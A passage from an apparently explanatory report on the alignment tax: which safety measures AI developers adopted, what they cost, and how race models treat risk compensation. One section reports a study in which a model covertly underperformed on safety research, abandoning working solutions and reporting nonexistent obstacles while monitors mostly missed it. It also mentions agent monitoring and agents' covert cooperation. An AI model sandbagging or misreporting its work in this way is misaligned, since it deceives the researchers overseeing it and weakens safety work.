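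American states were slower to require audits. Lawmakers in California and New York removed audit requirements from their bills before passing them. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act requires published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. Its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about OpenAI's revenue for 22 minutes, so a large developer that complies is probably more worried about its reputation than the fine.

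Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, but the audits do not begin until 2028. In August California's legislature passed SB 813, under which the state would certify organizations to test leading AI models by January 2028. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares such auditors to accounting firms. Both have the same weakness, which is that the company being audited usually pays the auditor.

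Developers started offering evaluators much more access in September 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (News International, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said they would welcome evaluators inside their companies. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes a public letter calling for independent oversight, signed by more than 100 AI experts. According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also been discussing an industry standards body, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

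Later that month, six companies, including Meta, signed the White House's AI accord, whose commitments include external audits. They had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives the dates for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic:

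- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies have promised the easy part of an audit. They must hire an auditor by a certain date, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the companies could meet the hiring deadline with an auditor that cannot see training records or publish its conclusions.

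The accord is voluntary, but it came from a government that had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and it included a company whose chief executive had reportedly opposed a standards body two weeks earlier. The timing of the developers' earlier offers is also ambiguous, because they followed both the Illinois law and the Hugging Face incident. But Anthropic began paying for embedded evaluators more than a year before Illinois will require any audit, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

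There is still no agreement on who should do the auditing. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead Hugging Face investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended. METR says it accepts no funding from leading developers. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government body could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers to assess.

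### Protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and can train away its refusals. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | What the attacker can spend |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
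| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

These are the attackers' budgets. A defender may have to spend much more, because it has to protect every route to the weights, while an attacker needs only one. RAND identified 38 ways to attack the weights, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the chips. It thought no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

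Staffing gives a rough idea of the cost at the lower levels. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic expected the security standard for its next class of models to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. At a hypothetical company with 5,000 employees who each cost $500,000 a year, that would be 250 to 500 people and $125–250 million a year. For a developer with OpenAI's revenue, this would be 0.5–1% of sales. That is far more than an audit costs, but much less than the $480 million a year the developer would lose if 2% of its customers left.

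Besides the cost of staff, security can slow everyone else's work. RAND recommends keeping copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and letting fewer people access them. Researchers may then have to wait for permission or use slower, restricted tools to run their experiments. Changes of this kind delayed OpenAI's research after the Hugging Face break-in. Security also conflicts with embedded evaluation, because every outsider with an employee's access is another person a spy could recruit.

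Even so, companies have a stronger private motive for security than for audits, because the developer suffers much of the loss if a stolen model lets a rival sell the product without paying to develop it. This should be enough to justify stopping criminals and ordinary insiders, which Anthropic's standard was designed to do. But the standard excluded state programs that specifically target the company, which is where RAND's higher levels begin. Preventing those attacks costs the most and mainly benefits the public, who would be in danger if a hostile government had a dangerous model. The decision rule therefore predicts that companies will stop well short of SL5 on their own.

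### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI made the largest promise to safety research of any developer, and also the vaguest. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team over the next four years. The team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was supposed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

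Because the pledge covered only computing power secured "to date", it became a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company's supply grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and its supply tripled each year. Two years later, the 20 units it had promised would have been 2.2% of its 900 units. In May 2024 Fortune reported that it had never been clear whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. At 5% a year, the share after two years would be about 0.6%.

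People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never came close to providing the 20% and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

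This supports the cost argument better than anything that happened with audits. The pledge was expensive and didn't immediately improve the product, and OpenAI lost few customers by breaking it. The company later spent money on monitoring, which protects it from its own agents now. Research on controlling superhuman AI might help only years later, and would help OpenAI's competitors just as much if OpenAI published it.

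It is hard to tell whether the pledge was an exception, because developers rarely separate safety spending from the rest of their research spending. A count by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, but this excludes research that companies don't publish. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. A company could easily meet such a target on paper by counting RLHF and most of its work on reliability, which it would have paid for anyway.

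### AI that does less safety work

AI models now do much of the work in safety research, and a model can make that research more expensive by doing it badly. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's work on matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

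Leike's method of converting a performance loss into computing power gives a rough estimate of this tax. If output is proportional to computing power, matching the higher rate takes 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 times as much computing power, a tax of 60%. That alone would be affordable, since alignment research that took 1% of a development budget, as in Leike's example, would take 1.6%.

The conversion does not work well here, because Astra did not say that it was holding back. OpenAI's staff had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist, and the company's monitors mostly missed the behavior. A researcher may drop a promising method after a false report that it failed, and running the same model again could produce the same false report. The team would have to check negative results by hand or with another model, and checking by hand takes skilled researchers' time, which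 is harder to buy than computing power.

OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. An open refusal would also have set the researchers back less, since they could have given the task to GPT-5.6 Sol the same day.

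## How well cost predicts what developers adopted

Leading developers could easily afford thorough outside audits but seldom commissioned them, yet OpenAI voluntarily paused its training, which cost much more. Some single cases support the claim that cost decides adoption and others contradict it, so testing the claim requires comparing many measures.

The table lists eleven safety measures and their estimated costs around the time developers were deciding whether to adopt them. The cheap measures improve the product, take less than 2% of the relevant computing power, or cost at most a few million dollars. The expensive ones take at least 20% of some computing budget or cost at least $90 million. If cost predicts adoption, at least three of the four leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) should have voluntarily adopted each cheap measure, and fewer than three should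 have adopted each expensive one.

| Measure | Main cost | Best estimate | Voluntary adopters among the four | Did cost predict this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Training, human ratings | 1.6% of pretraining compute, with a better product | All four | Yes |
| Filtering dangerous text from training data | Computing power | 0.83% of training compute | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes |
| Marking AI-made images and audio | Engineering | No published figure, probably small | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes |
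| Publishing a safety framework | Staff time | No published figure, probably small | All four | Yes |
| Watermarking AI-written text | Computing power | Negligible | Google | No |
| Outside audits with deep access | Fees, staff time | $0.5–5 million | None before summer 2026 | No |
| Bioweapon classifiers, first version | Computing power | 23.7% more at inference | Anthropic | Yes |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Computing power | 20% of the inference compute monitored | OpenAI | Yes |
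| Pausing training | Delay | $92–572 million for two weeks | OpenAI, Anthropic in part | Yes |
| Security against the most capable states | Staff, slower research | Probably over $125 million a year | None known | Yes |
| A fifth of computing power for safety research | Computing power | 20% of the supply in July 2023 | None (OpenAI pledged it but did not deliver) | Yes |

Cost correctly predicted the outcome for nine of the eleven measures, but guessing that none would spread widely would have been right for seven, because only four did. Still, all four were among the six low-cost measures. If cost made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 22 times, since only 15 of the 330 ways to pick four measures from eleven use low-cost ones alone.

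The result also depends on what counts as adoption. If one voluntary adopter is enough, cost correctly predicts eight results. These now include text watermarking, which Google adopted, and audits, which OpenAI and Anthropic began to accept in the summer of 2026. Cost no longer correctly predicts the results for the classifiers, the monitoring and the pauses.

Private benefit is the obvious alternative to cost as a predictor of adoption. Suppose that a measure spreads if it soon pleases customers or protects the developer's own systems. By a rough judgement, only RLHF, monitoring and pauses meet this condition, and the rule predicts only six of the eleven results. Reputation does not help distinguish the measures, since almost any of them could improve it. But private benefit does better at predicting which of the five expensive measures at least one developer accepted. It is right about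 monitoring, pauses, security and safety research, and wrong only about Anthropic's classifiers, which mainly protect the public.

### Records of kept and broken promises

Other researchers have scored companies' safety practices for their own purposes, and their scores provide a check on the table. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

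The average score was 53%, and companies ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The table shows some of the results.

| Commitment or item | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reporting what models can do | 100% |
| Marking AI-made images and audio (eight companies with such models) | 83.9% |
| Sharing safety information with other companies | 56.3% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34.4% |
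| Protecting model weights | 17% |
| Sharing safety information with governments | 12.5% |

The paper also gives 22.9% for protecting weights, but its company scores imply the lower figure of about 17%. Three companies met two of the three items, eleven met none, and no company met all three. The other two companies must therefore have met one each, for a total of 8 items out of 48.

Protecting weights is expensive, so its low score fits the claim that cost predicts adoption. The other low scores do not, because sharing information with a government agency and paying people who find faults both cost little. Every company reported what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since such reports also advertise the product. The researchers could score only what companies had published, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret,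 so the 17% for protecting weights may partly reflect secrecy.

Safety frameworks are a second record of what developers adopted. Twenty companies promised to publish one under commitments first made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR counted twelve that had done so by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight as having no framework at all. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. The missing companies included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes. Writing a policy is very cheap compared with training a model, so staff time can hardly explain why eight companies had not done it 19 months after the summit.

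The policies' contents fit the claim somewhat better, because fewer companies made the promises that would cost most to keep. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for stopping a release and eight for stopping development.

But many policies also lack elements that would take little effort to add. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

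The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. At $500,000 per employee, a team of ten internal auditors would cost $5 million a year. A company's leaders may instead object that such a team could challenge their decisions. Stelling and colleagues also found that most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which leaves the decision to the same leaders.

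The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic did best with a C+, and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) puts its score at 2.66 out of about 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index groups its indicators into six areas. Converting the grades in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary into points gives the nine companies an average of 1.6 for sharing information and 0.4 for existential safety, or preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity. Sharing information is cheap, while existential safety requires expensive research that brings in few sales. But the experts graded against absolute standards, so the low marks for existential safety may also reflect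 how hard the problem is.

One finding in the index fits the cost argument very well. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, the commitment most likely to cost them money, while publishing fuller frameworks. Yet OpenAI paused training less than two months after the index stopped collecting evidence, so a company that weakens a promise may still do what it had promised.

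### Text watermarking

Text watermarking is a particularly useful test of whether measures with a low alignment tax spread, because two rivals had working methods and made opposite choices about using them. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's method, SynthID-Text. Before the model writes each token, a program combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to give every possible next token a random score, such as 0 or 1. It then draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. The full method draws more candidates and compares them in a knockout tournament, with new scores in each round.

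Anyone who has the key can recalculate the scores, which average about 0.5 in ordinary text. Watermarked text has a higher average because, when the two candidates are different tokens, the winner has a score of 1 three times in four. With only one round and candidates that differ half the time, a watermarked passage of 200 tokens will contain about 125 scores of 1, whereas an ordinary passage will contain about 100 and rarely more than 114. When both candidates are the same, as they nearly always are after "2 + 2 =", choosing between them doesn't raise the average. This makes watermarks hard to detect in facts and computer code. Short passages are also hard to identify because they contain few scores.

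Google tested the watermarking method on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini models. It found no loss of quality and negligible extra computation. Google then began watermarking Gemini's text, although no law required it.

OpenAI had a prototype too but did not release it. According to a Wall Street Journal report on the company's internal documents, quoted in Willison (2024), nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed in April 2023 said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not, and 69% thought technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. In another survey that month, however, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one.

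OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gives different reasons for waiting. People could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and watermarking could stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language. Both concerns are reasonable, but OpenAI may also have feared losing users.

The survey provides an estimate of cost that does not depend on what OpenAI later decided. If the 30% had used ChatGPT a tenth less, total use would have fallen by about 3%, a much larger loss than the computing cost. By this estimate, text watermarking was not cheap for OpenAI. But people often do not do what they tell surveys they will do. Google's experiment does not settle the question either, because it tested whether people liked watermarked answers, and a student may like an answer but worry that a teacher can trace it.

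OpenAI's treatment of images suggests that the risk of losing users did play a part. It began attaching signed records of origin to all DALL·E 3 images in early 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google's invisible watermark, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Both steps came before the EU's rule on marking AI-generated content took effect. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had put images and audio first because people widely considered them riskier. But marking images probably also drives away fewer users than marking text, because more people want to pass off an essay as their own than a picture.

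The law then reduced the competitive disadvantage. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to make AI-generated content identifiable by machines. Developers who follow a voluntary code of practice are presumed to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Around 190 organizations have signed the code. If all the main developers mark their text, a user in Europe gains little by switching between them.

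Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from all new Claude models. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the Act as the reason, and reports a negligible effect on speed, no extra charge, and no effect on quality in internal tests. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic did not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. Anthropic did not adopt this measure, which has almost no alignment tax, until a law required it, although Google had published the method Anthropic now uses almost two years earlier.

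OpenAI announced its own text watermark, with narrower coverage, on 5 October. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that it will cover eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, only in the EU. API customers anywhere can switch it on for some models. These limits are consistent with OpenAI still thinking that watermarks put users off, but doubts about the technology could also explain them.

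Those doubts are well founded. OpenAI set its detector to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages, so a university that used it to check 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly accuse about 100 students. At that setting, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, but the rate fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. OpenAI is giving the detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations for now. People began evading watermarks before OpenAI's announcement. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes a free watermark-removal tool that became popular within hours of the August rollout.

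Developers have little reason to accept even a small loss of users for a watermark that is so easy to remove. The decision rule can therefore explain OpenAI's reluctance, which computing cost alone cannot explain.

### Why developers accepted some expensive measures

Incidents are the most obvious explanation for the expensive measures of 2026, since OpenAI's July pause and wider monitoring followed the Hugging Face break-in. But Meta's case suggests that an incident does not always lead a company to slow down, and Anthropic introduced its bioweapon classifiers as a precaution rather than in response to an incident.

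Companies may also have wanted to head off regulation. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face attack. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December there were three serious bills that would have let the government block dangerous models. The bills came too late to cause the pause in July, but OpenAI could have guessed that similar bills were coming. The evidence that regulatory pressure mattered is better for cheaper measures, since the Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

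Business customers' demand for reliable agents probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Laws can also create demand for safety measures. Borak (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s new watermarking could let AI businesses outsource EU compliance* that watermarked text could help companies that use Claude meet their own duties under the AI Act.

There is less evidence that staff pressure caused the pauses. The employees' statement on pacing AI development came out in late July, after OpenAI had shut down its training environment. Employees may have pressed for caution in private before then, or made it easier for the company to continue its pause.

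A commercial lead could make safety measures less of a burden. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include the largest American developers, averaged 74.4% on Wang and colleagues' scorecard, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Leading companies have more money and attract more scrutiny. But Anthropic and OpenAI were close rivals in 2026, and neither had a lead long enough to make a delay harmless.

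Most of these pressures grew at the same time, so we cannot tell from the events of 2026 how much each contributed. Anthropic's classifiers are more informative because they came a year earlier, when the company faced less pressure from incidents and lawmakers. Anthropic's leaders most likely adopted them because they believed the danger was real and wanted to follow the company's own policy.

### Why preventive measures spread slowly

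Everett Rogers, an American scholar of how innovations spread, offered an explanation for slow adoption that does not depend on price. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), he argued that people are slow to adopt a new practice, such as wearing a seat belt, that is meant to prevent a future harm. The benefit is delayed and may never be needed. It is also hard to see, because when prevention works, the harm does not occur. By contrast, a farmer who plants a better variety of corn sees the larger harvest the same year.

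RLHF is like the better corn, since a developer can compare the answers before and after training on the same day. Protecting model weights and having internal auditors are preventive measures, like the seat belt. Rogers' account predicts that even cheap preventive measures will spread slowly, which fits the results on internal audit better than the cost argument does. It also suggests that adoption will speed up after an accident makes the danger visible, as happened at OpenAI in 2026, even though the cost of monitoring or delay had not fallen.

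However, Rogers's explanation doesn't fit every case. Developers filter their training data even though the benefit is delayed and invisible. With text watermarks, a bigger problem than the delay is that the benefit goes to teachers and readers instead of the developer. Rogers also relied heavily on research about individuals' decisions, such as those about their health, while AI companies employ people whose job is to think about remote risks. Delay and invisibility are therefore probably an extra obstacle, in addition to the cost and to most of the benefit going to other people.

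### Weaknesses of the comparison

The comparison covers eleven measures and four developers. The developers copy one another, so their decisions are not independent. For example, Anthropic paused some training after OpenAI did. The list of measures is also incomplete, because companies rarely publish the ones they considered and rejected. Low-cost measures that nobody adopted are probably the most likely to be missing, which would make cost look like a better predictor than it is.

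Most of the figures come from the developers themselves. No outsider has measured OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead or the computing costs of Anthropic's classifiers. A company has reason to understate the cost of a measure it has adopted and advertises, and to exaggerate the cost of one it does not want.

Classifying the measures also takes judgement. If text watermarking counts as expensive because of lost users, and audits because of exposed secrets, cost predicts all eleven results. Reclassifying watermarking is fair, since OpenAI's survey came before its decision and measured the likely loss. Reclassifying audits is harder to justify. The main evidence that companies consider outside scrutiny so costly is how hard they have resisted it, so using that cost to explain their resistance would be circular.

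Adoption can also affect cost, since using a measure often makes it cheaper. The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% after the company had begun using them. Judged by the later figure alone, they would look like a low-cost measure, but Anthropic accepted a much higher overhead when it adopted them. RLHF became faster as OpenAI reused its code and data, and Anthropic didn't have to invent its own watermark because Google had published one. Ideally, every estimate would date from just before the decision to adopt. The 0.83% estimate for filtering comes from a 2025 study, but some developers may have started filtering earlier, when it could have cost more.

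### Verdicts on the three readings

A low cost is not sufficient for adoption. Eight of the twenty companies that promised a safety framework had not published a full one by December 2025, and seven of the twelve that had published one scored zero on internal audit. Text watermarking is weaker evidence in OpenAI's case, because the company might have lost users, but Anthropic also waited for the law, even though it describes the cost as negligible.

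Developers have sometimes accepted expensive measures without being forced to, as Anthropic did with its first classifiers and OpenAI did with its monitoring and July pause. The second reading, that they never do, is therefore also false. The milder claim that expensive measures seldom spread without a mandate holds up much better, since none of the five in the table was adopted by more than two of the four developers.

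The evidence moderately supports the third reading, that cost is the best single predictor, when the question is which measures become standard across the industry. Cost correctly predicted nine of eleven results, compared with six for private benefit and seven for always guessing "no". Reclassifying two or three measures could remove that advantage. Private benefit better predicted which expensive measures at least one company would accept, and was right about four of the five.

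## Whether cheaper safety measures lower risk when developers compete

A low alignment tax makes a safety measure more likely to spread, but does not necessarily make AI less dangerous. A developer that adopts the measure can keep the same model and lower its risk, or build a more powerful model with about the same risk as before. Most research on this choice consists of mathematical models of races between developers, whose results differ on how much of the safety gain remains.

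### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

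One can read the alignment tax in this model as 1/µ, the share of the capability range that a team gives up by being completely safe. If µ is 1, complete safety lowers the most capable team's score to that of the least capable team with no precautions. If µ is 2, the team gives up half as much.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε/n to its risk of causing a disaster. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), so each team chooses that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the probability of disaster when e = 1, calculated from this formula and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams.

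| What each team knows | Two teams, tax 1 | Two teams, tax ½ | Five teams, tax 1 | Five teams, tax ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but when teams know only their own capability and the tax is low, extra teams can reduce the risk slightly, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. More surprisingly, the race is also more dangerous when every team's capability is public. The leading team then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second, so it sets its safety at its lead divided by e, and takes fewer precautions when its lead is narrow.

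Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objected that in this model the smallest advantage guarantees victory. When they gave luck a larger role, public knowledge often made the race safer than private knowledge, because teams that were far apart competed less hard. When they assumed that losing teams could also cause disasters, the risk increased, partly because each team could rely on the others' safety work instead of doing its own.

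Halving the tax reduces the risk in every row of the table, and Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher µ always lowers the risk. But in their model, each team's capability is fixed and the team chooses only how many safety precautions to skip, so it cannot use a safety breakthrough to build a more powerful and more dangerous system.

### Spending a breakthrough on performance

Robert Trager and four colleagues removed this restriction in a 2022 working paper on the tradeoff between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of their model with Trager, explains how a safety breakthrough can fail to make AI safer:

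1. For each level of safety, there is a highest level of performance that a developer can reach. A developer that accepts more risk can build a more capable system.
2. A breakthrough makes each level of performance safer. If developers went on building the same systems, the risk would fall.
3. Extra performance now adds less risk than it used to, so developers build more powerful systems to get ahead of their rivals.
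4. The added risk cancels some or all of the original gain.

This is risk compensation, taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky step less dangerous.

An example with invented numbers shows how the size of the breakthrough matters. Two developers compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each can release a standard or an advanced model. If they release the same kind, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one releases an advanced model, it has a 60% chance. A disaster destroys the prize for both. Each standard model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and each advanced model has a 25% chance. For simplicity, the two developers' risks add up.

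At first both release standard models, and each can expect 50% × 90% × $100 billion = $45 billion. If only one developer switched to the advanced model, it would expect 60% × 70% × $100 billion = $42 billion. Then a breakthrough cuts the risk of every model by 80%. If both keep their standard models, each can now expect $49 billion, but a developer that switches alone can expect 60% × 94% × $100 billion = $56.4 billion, so both switch.

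| Cut in each model's risk | Model both release | Total risk if both kept the standard model | Actual total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | Standard | 8% | 8% |
| 60% | Advanced | 4% | 20% |
| 80% | Advanced | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | Advanced | 1% | 5% |

After the 80% cut, the developers compensate fully, so the total risk ends where it began. After the 90% cut, they compensate partially, and the risk falls to 5% instead of 1%. The 60% cut doubles the risk and leaves both developers worse off, with $40 billion each.

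Modeling Cooperation considers this last kind of result highly unlikely in practice. In Trager's model, it requires both an improvement that applies at all levels of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. The example shares the first feature, because each breakthrough cuts the risk of both models by the same proportion. The example probably also exaggerates the jump by offering only two models, since real developers can take smaller steps.

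The main exception to risk compensation occurs when developers have no practical way to increase performance further. In the example, both developers are already releasing the most powerful model available after the 80% cut, so a further cut to 90% halves the risk. In Trager's model, too, safety improvements always reduce risk once developers reach a level of performance that is prohibitively expensive to exceed. Developers who care little about safety are the most likely to be at this limit already. Safety research may therefore do the most good when developers are reckless, while a small improvement may achieve little among developers who were holding back more powerful models.

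The model doesn't account for the possibility that the same research could also raise the limit. This matters for measures with a negative tax, such as RLHF, because they improve the product. That helps them spread, but it also makes them the measures most likely to let developers build something more powerful.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a similar pattern in a race between states whose knowledge grows over time. Safety improvements could raise total risk at first, but past a certain level of safety, every further improvement lowered it. More hostile rivals reached that level sooner because they needed less encouragement to deploy the most powerful version.

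### Compensation without a rival

Competition usually strengthens risk compensation, but it can also occur with a single developer. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the EA Forum, considers one company that chooses a level of capability C after other people have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of surviving is e^(−C/S), and the company's payoff if everyone survives is C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The company does best by choosing C = S − k.

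If k is 0, the chance of survival is always 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If k is 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 leads the company to triple C from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%. But if C cannot exceed 1, the same safety work raises the chance of survival to 78%. These results depend on the particular formula for survival and on the assumption that the company's payoff keeps growing with capability. A company that expected little benefit from further capability would keep more of the safety gain.

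One commenter doubted that AI companies were holding back enough for this to matter. The post's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought this could change as AI became more dangerous. By 2026 it had changed somewhat, as OpenAI had paused training and shelved a model over safety problems. A company that is waiting for better safeguards will move faster once it has them.

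### Compute prices and subsidies

A government could also try to influence the race through the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

- performance: p = B × X_p^β
- safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly computing power improves safety and performance, respectively. The alignment tax, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

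If a developer doubles the computing power it devotes to each use, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. With θ = 0.5 the chance rises to 91%, and with θ = 2 it falls to 86%. Jensen and colleagues found that for identical developers, cheaper computing power reduces safety when θ is greater than α/β and improves it when θ is smaller. Research that lowers the tax far enough would therefore also cause cheaper chips to make the race safer instead of more dangerous.

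Subsidizing one developer lowers risk if the subsidy is large enough. The others can no longer compete, so the subsidized developer can both win and be very safe. This assumes that developers value only winning. A developer that also valued performance for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance instead of safety. A smaller subsidy can increase risk, because rivals reduce their own safety to keep up.

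Whether it is better to subsidize the more cautious developer depends on what caution means. If it means believing that safety is difficult, the cautious developer is the better one to subsidize when the gap in beliefs is very wide and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it means expecting a larger loss from a disaster, subsidizing the less cautious developer is often better, because that developer then feels less pressure to cut corners and its cautious rival will not cut many in response. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them in general, so the claims are weak grounds for choosing which company to support.

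### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays the firm's arrival at AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

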